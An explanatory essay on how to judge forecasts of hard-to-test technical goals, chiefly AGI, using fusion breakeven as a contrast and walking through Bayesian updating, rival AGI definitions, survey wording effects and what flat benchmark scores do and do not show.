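# Standards of evidence for forecasting hard-to-test technical goals such as general intelligence

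## What a hard-to-test goal is and what a forecast of one rests on

A hard-to-test goal is a technical goal that lacks an agreed test for success, an agreed measure of partial progress, or both. The main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Two others are whole brain emulation, running a working copy of a particular brain in software, and molecular manufacturing, building products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. People still forecast dates for these goals, and governments and investors have begun to plan around the dates for AGI. People usually judge a forecast by waiting to see whether it comes true, but this works badly when they haven't agreed on what would count as reaching the goal.

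Forecasts of fusion energy make a useful contrast with forecasts of advanced AI. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company, is building SPARC, a tokamak, which holds hot fuel in place with magnets. In an interview with Zawya, *Fusion could anchor future clean energy mix, says CFS CEO*, chief executive Bob Mumgaard said that in 2027 SPARC should produce more energy than it takes to power the fusion process, a threshold that physicists write as Q>1. For advanced AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task.

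Each forecast names an event and a date. To check the SPARC forecast, someone will divide one measured quantity by another. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), an American laser laboratory, has already passed the threshold using a different method. In April 2025 it delivered 2.08 megajoules of laser energy to a target and got 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy back, according to a Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) also records the resulting ratio of 4.13. The lasers drew far more energy than they delivered, so anyone who forecasts "net energy" has to say which energy counts as the input, so that sceptics and enthusiasts get the same number.

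Outsiders can also track progress on SPARC before the forecast's date arrives. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), the company's chief science officer recalls that the plasma physicists who looked at SPARC worried only about whether CFS could build the magnets. CFS proved one type of magnet in a large prototype in 2021 and another in 2024, and it has since tested 13 production magnets. POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reported that in July 2026 Mumgaard put the machine at about 80 percent complete but gave no update on the completion date. Shankland works for CFS, which has good reason to sound sure of its own machine. But the company's tone matters less because anyone can check the forecast by whether SPARC shows a Q above one by the end of 2027.

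Nobody can follow the AI forecast in this way. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days after the release Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a researcher and critic of such claims, thought that the same model might meet one or two items on a list of ten that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, as Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reported. The survey's wording is stricter than most, but "every task" still leaves open which tasks count and who judges them, so there is no reason to expect less disagreement in 2047.

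### Three difficulties

"Hard to test" covers three difficulties, and a goal can suffer from one of them without the others.

A goal can be hard to test because people lack an agreed operational definition, one that specifies which observations would settle whether anyone has reached the goal. Fusion researchers have more than one operational definition of ignition. NIF achieved what Wurzel and Hsu call hot-spot ignition in August 2021, when burning began to spread through the fuel. It achieved ignition as the American National Academies define it, with more fusion energy out than laser energy in, only in December 2022. Between those dates, two physicists could have argued about whether NIF had reached ignition, but they could have settled the argument quickly by saying which definition they meant.

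That remedy is not yet available for AGI. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use, many of which would not settle a dispute even if everyone adopted them. A report on AGI timing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, so a judge would have to decide how many exceptions "virtually" allows. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that no generally accepted empirical test exists and notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman acknowledged this vagueness, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk*. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions several years ago but still falls short of others.

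Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a recurring cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, someone else writes a program that passes it, and people then decide that the test never required intelligence, because they can see how the program works. Sometimes they are right. A forecaster who bets that a machine will pass such a test may therefore win the bet without persuading anyone that the machine is intelligent.

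Another difficulty is the lack of an agreed measure of partial progress, which can affect even a goal with a precisely defined endpoint. A proof of an open conjecture in mathematics is either valid or not, but there is no way to measure how nearly complete it is, and a mathematician who has worked on the problem for ten years may be a week from the end or no closer than at the start. Progress in fusion is easier to measure, since Wurzel and Hsu can plot record energy gains against the dates of the experiments. For AGI, Burnell and Kelly (2026), both of Google DeepMind, write in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that it is hard to know how close the goal is because researchers lack empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence. Many test scores exist, but there is no agreed way to combine them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a system that beats humans in 80 percent of domains,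 which may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contains.

The last difficulty is that forecasters have no resolved forecasts to learn from. A weather forecaster who says "70 percent chance of rain" on a hundred days can count how many of those days were wet. AGI would happen once, and by most accounts it hasn't happened, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. Some old predictions gave dates that have passed, and those were wrong, but this does little to help us rank forecasters whose dates are still ahead. A survey similar to the one cited above, conducted a year earlier, put the median at 2060. The estimate therefore moved 13 years in one year, and there is no outcome to show which answer was better.

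Sarma and colleagues observe that a person can be reliable on short, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will pass a given score by a given year, and unreliable on long, vague ones. AI researchers know the field but have no special training in forecasting, while "superforecasters" with proven records on short-range questions mostly don't know the field. There is no evidence on how to weigh the two groups' forecasts against each other, and agreeing on a test for AGI and a scale leading up to it would not provide any.

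| Goal | Agreed finish line | Agreed measure of partial progress | Resolved forecasts to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | No; rival definitions | No; many separate test scores | None for the goal, many for single tests |
| Whole brain emulation | In part; a copy that behaves like the original, with no agreed test of likeness | In part; neurons and connections mapped | None for the goal |
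| Molecular manufacturing | In part; clear for one product, unclear for a general factory | No | None for the goal |
| Fusion power | Yes; energy gain, or electricity sold to a grid | Yes for energy gain, less so for cost | Some for energy gain, none for a commercial plant |

The entries marked "in part" need explanation. A laboratory can count the neurons it has mapped, but there is no agreed sense in which a finished map that doesn't run is half an emulation. For molecular manufacturing, an engineer could write a fair test for one machine that assembles one product to one design, but supporters describe the goal as a general-purpose factory, and how general it must be is undecided. Fusion also gets harder to measure as the goal shifts from energy gain to cheap electricity. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, warn that the Lawson criterion, the physical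 condition behind energy gain, is only one of many equally important factors in whether a fusion concept becomes commercially viable.

### How evidence moves a forecast

Suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen by Friday. The customer has good evidence for a forecast, a record showing that 10 of the builder's last 40 kitchens were ready on the promised day. Those 40 jobs are a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a base rate for it. They give the customer a prior, the probability of a claim before a particular piece of evidence comes in. Here the prior is 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3.

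On Wednesday the customer sees that the tiles are up. In the past, the tiles were up two days before the deadline in 9 of the 10 jobs that finished on time, and in 9 of the 30 that finished late. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. That is 90 percent divided by 30 percent, or 3. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, combines the two numbers:

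odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

With H for the claim and E for the evidence, the same rule reads:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = (P(H) / P(not H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not H))

For the kitchen, multiplying odds of 1 to 3 by 3 gives 1 to 1, so the chance of a finished kitchen on Friday rises from 25 to 50 percent. Counting past jobs gives the same result, since 9 of the 18 jobs with the tiles up by Wednesday finished on time.

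Suppose the customer had also noticed the builder's van outside the house, and that the van had been there on the Wednesday of all 40 past jobs. The van was there whether the kitchen finished on time or late, so seeing it would give a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the odds unchanged, even though it looks like a sign of progress. An observation is informative to the extent that it occurs more often when the claim is true than when it is false.

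SPARC fits this scheme fairly well, although its prior depends on the choice of reference class. A forecaster who counts past tokamaks starts with low odds, because none has reached Q>1. One who gives more weight to designs with a wide margin starts higher, because CFS designed SPARC to reach a Q above 10. Both should raise their odds after the magnet tests. If the magnets were the reviewers' main doubt, working magnets are much more likely if SPARC succeeds than if it fails.

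For AGI, these ingredients are mostly missing. Without an agreed definition of success, two forecasters may use the same label for different claims. Without an agreed scale, they have to guess how probable an observation would be if AGI were close and how probable if it were far off. AGI Society notes that Astra scored 62.7 percent under standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. To turn 99.9 percent into a likelihood ratio, a forecaster would need to know how often systems that fall short of AGI score that high, and there is no set of past cases to count.

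Bayes' rule is useful even when the inputs are guesses. It requires each forecaster to estimate how likely the evidence would be if AGI were near and how likely it would be if AGI were not, while most people offer only the first ("this is just what we'd see if AGI were near"). It also shows where forecasters disagree. If one person puts the likelihood ratio at 5 and another at 1.1, they can argue about the ratio before they argue about the date.

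### What "standard of evidence" means

A standard of evidence for forecasts specifies which observations should change a forecast, by how much, and how much evidence someone needs before acting on it. Bayes' rule covers the first two but cannot settle the third, which also depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a 50 percent chance that a kitchen will be finished is high enough for planning an ordinary supper at home but far too low for inviting forty guests.

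The same holds for public decisions. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose differently, since a government official and a venture capitalist may not give the same weight to security risks and the benefits of innovation. They add that defence planners prepare for some contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are. So a forecast can justify some cheap preparation even when it is too weak to believe outright. But even a forecast that is probably right may not justify an action that would be ruinous if the forecast were wrong.

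Forecasters of hard-to-test goals rely on a few kinds of evidence. Some point to the absence of measured progress, and others to the number of years people have tried and failed. Many track a countable substitute for the goal, such as a benchmark score or the computing power used to train a model. Others reason by analogy from earlier technologies or from what evolution has produced. Experts contribute roadmaps, which are ordered milestones they expect to lead to the goal, and give their opinions in surveys and public predictions.

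## Turning an undefined capability into a question that can be settled

Forecasters can't use any of this evidence to update a forecast of AGI until they say what event they are forecasting. The history of the term gives little guidance, because even its early users meant partly different things by it. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell et al., Google DeepMind) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, which described systems that rival the human brain and could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, who didn't know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same term as the title of a book that put more weight on learning to solve unfamiliar problems. Researchers have since built separate measures for doing work, for learning, and for several other things.

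### A single test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with this game because thinking was hard to define. Anyone can settle the replacement question by counting how often the judges guess wrong.

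In 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman persuaded about a third of the judges at a London event that it was human after five minutes of typed conversation. Its makers presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its odd English and limited knowledge. The result did not show that Goostman could do what a 13-year-old can do. Turing's test can also penalize real ability, because a machine that multiplies large numbers instantly reveals that it isn't human. In Turing's sample dialogue, the machine waits about 30 seconds and then gets an addition wrong.

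Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, requires several tests at once, which makes a trick like Goostman's less useful. Its question on "weakly general AI" resolves when one system meets four conditions:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
- It scores 90 percent on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam.
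- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

A companion question on the first "general AI system" has harder requirements. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems, and control a robot that can assemble a model car from written instructions.

These lists remove much of the ambiguity, but some of the items have little to do with intelligence. One refers to the Loebner Prize, which last ran in 2019. A system could do research-level mathematics and the "weak" question would stay open if nobody ran the Atari trial. Software that did every office job would fail the harder question's list if it couldn't control a robot. A forecaster who gives a late date for the harder question may simply be pessimistic about robotics, and a reader can't tell from the date alone.

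### Batteries and levels

A longer list of abilities reduces the influence of any one odd requirement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors defined AGI as matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. As Aguilera Briones describes it, they took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities based on correlations between people's scores on different tests. When they tested AI systems on these abilities, they found a "jagged" profile, strong on tasks that rely on knowledge and very weak in storing new long-term memories. Exam scores don't show this memory weakness, but an adult who forgot each day's events overnight couldn't hold most jobs.

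Burnell and colleagues think earlier efforts, this one included, cover too little of human cognition and compare machines with people too loosely. Their framework starts from ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight. Evaluators then work in three stages.

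1. They give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that the system can't have trained on the answers. An independent party audits the tasks and the results.
2. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
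3. For each faculty they work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues would say that a system has a significant weakness if it outperforms 95 percent of people on reasoning but only 30 percent on social cognition, and they would expect it to struggle with at least some real work. They expect a system above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

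The median standard is stricter than it sounds. Half the sample lies above the median on any one faculty, so if the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would be above it on all ten. The real share would be larger, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it would be at most half. Most people would therefore fall short of this standard, even though humans are the usual example of general intelligence.

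A system can also pass without the intended ability. If the test tasks leak into its training data, or if a task meant to test attention mostly rewards memory, the profile will overstate its abilities. Burnell and colleagues list these problems among their sources of uncertainty, along with randomness, since the same system can give very different answers to the same task. In March 2026 they also judged existing tests insufficient to carry out the plan, with large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good existing tests were public.

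In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind proposed several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold, rating a system by how well it performs and across how wide a range of tasks. An "emerging" general system is about as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks, and a "competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults on most of them. The higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile, reaching the 99th, and outperforming everyone. According to Aguilera Briones, the proposal rated the leading language models "emerging" and reserved "competent" for what most people had meant by AGI.

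Levels allow two people to agree that systems have improved even if they disagree about what to call them. But someone must choose the tasks, and levels describe systems with uneven abilities poorly. A system at the 99th percentile on 45 percent of tasks and the 10th percentile on the rest would fall short of "competent", even though it might do work that very few people can do.

### Learning speed, jobs and votes

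François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, rejects performance as the thing to measure. A chess program that has played a billion games plays well, and on his view this reveals little about its intelligence. He measures how efficiently a system turns what it already has into new skill. In simplified form:

efficiency = skill reached on unfamiliar tasks / (built-in knowledge + experience used)

If two students reach the same grade in Finnish, one after 100 hours of study and the other after 1,000, the first has shown more of what Chollet calls intelligence, provided neither already knew a related language such as Estonian. This is hard to measure in AI systems because outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on, so they can't tell how unfamiliar a puzzle was, and a developer could train a model on thousands of home-made puzzles of the same type. The measure can also miss useful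 ability, because a system that learned slowly but already knew medicine, law and engineering would score poorly and still be able to do work in those fields.

Economic definitions of AGI measure a system by the work it can do. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In principle, someone could check this against wages and output, which companies can't easily fake. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes a trial of economic work in which an AI system ran a small shop in San Francisco. The system fell behind on the rent and granted leave indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

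Which work counts as "economically valuable" changes over time, though. In 1800 most work was farm work, so tractors and combine harvesters would go much of the way toward meeting a definition based on a list of valuable jobs fixed then. If the list is instead updated as the economy changes, machines may never meet the definition, because work that machines do cheaply loses its share of economic value. A capable system can also fail the economic test because the law requires a human doctor's signature or because customers prefer a human teacher.

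For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It described AGI as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Counting the panelists' votes settles the question even if nobody ever designs a satisfactory test. But the event being forecast is now agreement among panelists, which could come early if declaring AGI became fashionable, or be delayed for decades if panelists raised their standards with every new model.

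Resolving a forecast by panel vote also makes a percentage ambiguous, because it could mean the expected share of the vote or the chance of winning it. In the forum post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and a reader objected that this misreported the answers to the question. Someone who expects 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that it will not win the vote, rather than giving it a 23 percent chance of winning.

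### How much the wording moves the date

The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that for the latest survey, in December 2024, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained, the sample size given in its notice, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It published the results in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old and predated GPT-6 Astra. AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

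AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), with wording mostly unchanged from earlier editions. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it. The table shows the year by which the combined answers gave each event a 50 percent chance.

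| Answers collected | Respondents in the survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the first date in the 2022 row. In 2016 the answer for high-level machine intelligence was 2061.)

In the latest edition of the AI Impacts survey, respondents put full automation 56 years later than high-level machine intelligence, but under AI Impacts' definitions it can't come later. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation.

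According to the forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each question went to different participants, so individual respondents didn't contradict themselves. The survey is therefore something like an experiment on wording, in which similar groups of researchers considered nearly the same future and gave dates two generations apart. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation takes longer because it also requires economic deployment, but respondents were instructed to ignore adoption, so the question excludes deployment. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says the cause is unclear and that differences in definition and phrasing may contribute. One plausible cause is that "every task" stays abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and plumbers and the awkward parts of their jobs.

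A year of AI progress moved the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence by five years between the 2023 and 2024 editions. Within the 2024 edition, changing the wording of the question moved the date by 56 years. Anyone who quotes 2042 as "when researchers expect AGI" has chosen one wording, and that choice affects the date far more than the latest year of progress did.

Each survey respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning these answers into one date means fitting a continuous curve to each respondent's three pairs and then combining the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose a respondent gives 10 percent within ten years, 25 percent within twenty and 40 percent within forty. Her median depends on how the analyst extends the curve past her last answer,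 because none of her answers reaches 50 percent.

Dates from a vote like the Forecasting Research Institute's need similar care. Suppose a panelist gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and names 2060 as the median year if they do. Because 2060 is conditional on that agreement, her answers imply only a 40 percent chance by 2060 (half of 80 percent), and the chance reaches 50 percent only later. Treating her 2060 and AI Impacts' 2042 as if both were plain medians would make the two forecasts look closer than they are. The institute's event also leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to reach than "every task", so the two dates would be for different events anyway.

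According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, earlier than any of AI Impacts' dates. Some of that difference may reflect real disagreement about AI, but a forecaster can't tell how much until the same people answer the same question.

### Three definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

The dispute that followed the release of GPT-6 Astra shows that the same problem arises with a system that already exists. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When they asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Gary Marcus complained that announcing AGI before defining it muddies the debate, and he thinks Astra falls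 short of the usual definitions anyway. Whether he is right about Astra depends on the definition, so a few are worth trying.

OpenAI's own charter offers a standard to start from: a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard lists Astra's scores as 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests automating workflows with many steps. Astra also took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, down from 75 for its predecessor. These are good signs of autonomy. But showing that Astra outperforms humans at most valuable work would require knowing how people do on the same tasks and how much of the economy such tasks represent. The tests also exclude physical work. Astra may be close to the charter's standard for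 some office work, but these scores don't show that it meets it.

Astra does much better on Chollet's definition. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves, it solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, and Live Science reports that it needed 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than human solvers on average. Without the adapter, it did much worse, although human testers almost always solve these games. The result therefore depends on whether the adapter counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues argue for evaluating a system whole, with any built-in tools, and by that rule the higher score counts. They concede that the intelligence people credit to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. ARC Prize's standard setup allows a fairer comparison between companies. Even the higher score shows efficient learning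 only in closed games with fixed rules.

We cannot yet use Burnell and colleagues' framework to judge Astra. Astra would presumably score high on problem solving, given its mathematics and programming, but a profile must cover all ten faculties, and four lacked adequate tests when the framework came out.

One system therefore gets "not shown", "yes or no, depending on the setup" and "not yet measurable". In a similar exercise, Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test an earlier claim that generative AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the Hendrycks battery and Chollet's definition, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without data on machines replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the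 scoring, so the exact verdicts deserve limited weight. But the two exercises together suggest that a new result can reopen the verdict under one definition and barely affect the others, as Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 did for Chollet's definition.

Because people define AGI in several ways, they would probably go on arguing about whether it had arrived even if it had. The dispute is therefore about equally likely in either case, which makes its likelihood ratio close to 1. Huxiu argues that the dispute proves AGI hasn't arrived, since a real arrival would end it, but that would follow only if people were arguing about one definition.

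A more recent poll also found researchers split. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Another 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 52.4 percent said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but if these researchers had been a panel deciding by majority vote, they would have ruled that AGI did not yet exist.

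### Whether a bad definition is worse than none

These results give some support to people who would rather leave AGI undefined. A poor definition can end a debate too early, and a precise date for the wrong event looks more informative than it is. The choice of definition also matters outside forecasting. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the working definition decides when a company can say "we have arrived", and that this can move valuations and trigger or delay regulation. A definition from a company with a stake in the outcome may still be sound, but it needs outside checking, as a safety standard would if the regulated firm had written it.

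OpenAI and Microsoft learned how awkward it can be to rely on an undefined capability when their contract tied rights to the arrival of AGI. According to Huxiu, they have since replaced that trigger with a fixed term. Neither company can dispute whether a date has passed, though the date has no connection with intelligence.

A forecast can't be scored unless people can determine whether the event happened. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 70 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. If AGI arrives by then, they score 0.09 and 0.64. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.04. If nobody can tell whether it arrived, neither gets a score, and both can keep claiming they were right.

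The two sides can both have most of what they want if forecasters keep the test and the goal apart. Let C be the event that a system meets some imperfect criterion by 2035, and G the event that a system has the intended ability by then. Then:

P(G) = P(C) × P(G | C) + P(not C) × P(G | not C)

Suppose a forecaster thinks a criterion for general intelligence is 80 percent likely to be met by 2035. She gives general intelligence itself a 40 percent chance if the criterion is met and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. Her overall probability for general intelligence is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 33 percent. In 2035 others can score her 80 percent forecast. They may never be able to score the 40 percent estimate, but they can dispute it because she stated it. Reporting the 80 percent as the chance of AGI would be misleading, since she puts that chance at 33 percent.

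This defence weakens once money or law depends on the criterion, because developers then have a reason to train for it directly. Such training makes the criterion more likely to be met but lowers P(G | C), perhaps by a lot. So a rough definition may be good enough for a forecasting site but a bad basis for a contract or statute.

In either setting, a short definition leaves out details needed to settle the question. Aguilera Briones gives the example of "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much access and effort each side gets. A usable question also needs a judge, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if the test stops being run, as the Loebner Prize did.

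## What the absence of measured progress shows

A low benchmark score can be accurate and still be a poor guide to scores a few months later. In March 2026 the best AI system scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's test of unfamiliar games, according to the organisation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). People who think AGI is far off often cite scores like this, reasoning that a machine close to general intelligence could play a simple puzzle game. Less than six months later, in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under standard conditions.

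### The detection rule

A lack of measured progress is evidence that a goal is far off only to the extent that progress would have been visible if the goal were near. A hiker who sees no lights ahead on a clear night can conclude that the next village is a long way off, but in thick fog she can conclude almost nothing, because she would see no lights even if the village were 200 metres away.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that a goal is near, or odds of 1 to 4. She runs a test that registers progress with probability 0.8 if the goal is near and 0.1 if it is far, and it registers none. That result has probability 0.2 if the goal is near and 0.9 if it is far, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Her odds fall to about 1 to 18, a probability of about 5 percent. With a less sensitive test, which registers progress with probability 0.15 if the goal is near and 0.1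 if it is far, the same result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.9, or about 0.94, and her probability would fall only to 19 percent.

| Chance of registering progress if the goal is near | Chance if it is far | Probability of "near" after no progress | Probability of "near" after progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 5% | 67% |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 19% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | 18% | 79% |

The bottom row describes a test that rarely gives a positive result but almost never gives a false alarm. A forecaster can mostly ignore its failures and still take a success very seriously, because a success would raise her probability a lot but is unlikely, while a failure would lower it slightly and is very likely. Before she runs any of these tests, the average of the probabilities she could end up with, weighted by how likely each is, is still 20 percent.

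Evidence from many weak tests can add up. If ten independent tests with the same 0.15 and 0.1 probabilities all detected nothing, her probability would fall to about 12 percent. But tests of AI systems often share flaws. If all ten wiped the system's memory between moves, ten failures would provide little more evidence than one.

### Three routes to a goal

No one has built AGI, so forecasters have no past cases to show how likely a test is to detect progress toward it. They have to estimate that likelihood from some idea of how people will reach AGI.

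Progress toward a technical goal may be steady, with each improvement adding a little measurable ability. Record energy gains in fusion fit this pattern fairly closely. If AGI develops the same way, a good test should show most of the rise before the goal is reached, and a flat score is strong evidence that the goal is far off.

Measured progress may also be absent because the goal needs many parts that work only together. A bicycle with no chain and no pedals won't carry anyone up a hill, and adding only the pedals doesn't help. A hill-climbing test would give the same result for both bicycles, although the one with pedals is nearer to working. When a goal is like this, a flat score is little evidence of how many parts are missing, and a forecaster would do better to count the parts.

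Researchers may instead be searching for one missing idea. The score then stays flat until someone has the idea, and it looks the same a month before as twenty years before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, has collected historical cases of inventors who doubted their goal shortly before they reached it. ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, is a recent small-scale example. Companies made language models far larger over the next five years, but the models still did poorly on these puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* credits the eventual breakthrough to test-time reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before answering, and adds that models without it still do poorly. The low scores were good evidence that larger models alone were not enough, but they gave no indication of when someone would find what was missing.

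A forecaster who isn't sure which route applies can average over them. Suppose she gives equal weight to a steady climb and to parts that work only together. If the goal is near, her test has a 0.8 probability of showing progress on the first route and 0.15 on the second. If the goal isn't near, the probability is 0.1 on either route. The probability of seeing no progress if the goal is near is then 0.525, the average of 0.2 and 0.85. Dividing this by 0.9, the probability of seeing no progress if the goal isn't near, gives a likelihood ratio of 0.58. If she sees no progress, her probability that the goal is near therefore falls from 20 percent to about 13 percent, and the chance that a near goal depends on parts that work only together rises from 50 percent to about 81 percent.

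### Goertzel and Wigmore's argument

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), Goertzel and Wigmore, who were trying to build AGI, argue that its parts work only together. They note that researchers can think of reasonable final tests, such as a robot earning a university degree on the same terms as human students, but can't say what would show that a system is halfway there. Suggested tests include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, passing an elementary school's reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game. For each, some researchers think only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others suspect a program built just for that test could too. The only way to find out is for many people to try hard for a long time to build such a program.

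Their explanation begins with "cognitive synergy", the idea that general intelligence depends on several components helping each other. If human-level AGI needed ten components, a system with all ten would be generally intelligent, one with eight would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven could hardly do anything. They don't claim that the number is ten, or that only one set of components would work.

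Synergy would explain why a half-finished general system scores badly but not why a high score fails to show progress, so they add a stronger claim, "tricky cognitive synergy". They suppose that for any task, someone could build a system that is much simpler than six of the ten components and does the task better than those six do. This is plausible because a component that has to cooperate with nine others needs flexibility that a standalone program doesn't need. In their own project, OpenCog, fitting a process into the larger system usually took more work than building a similar process to run alone.

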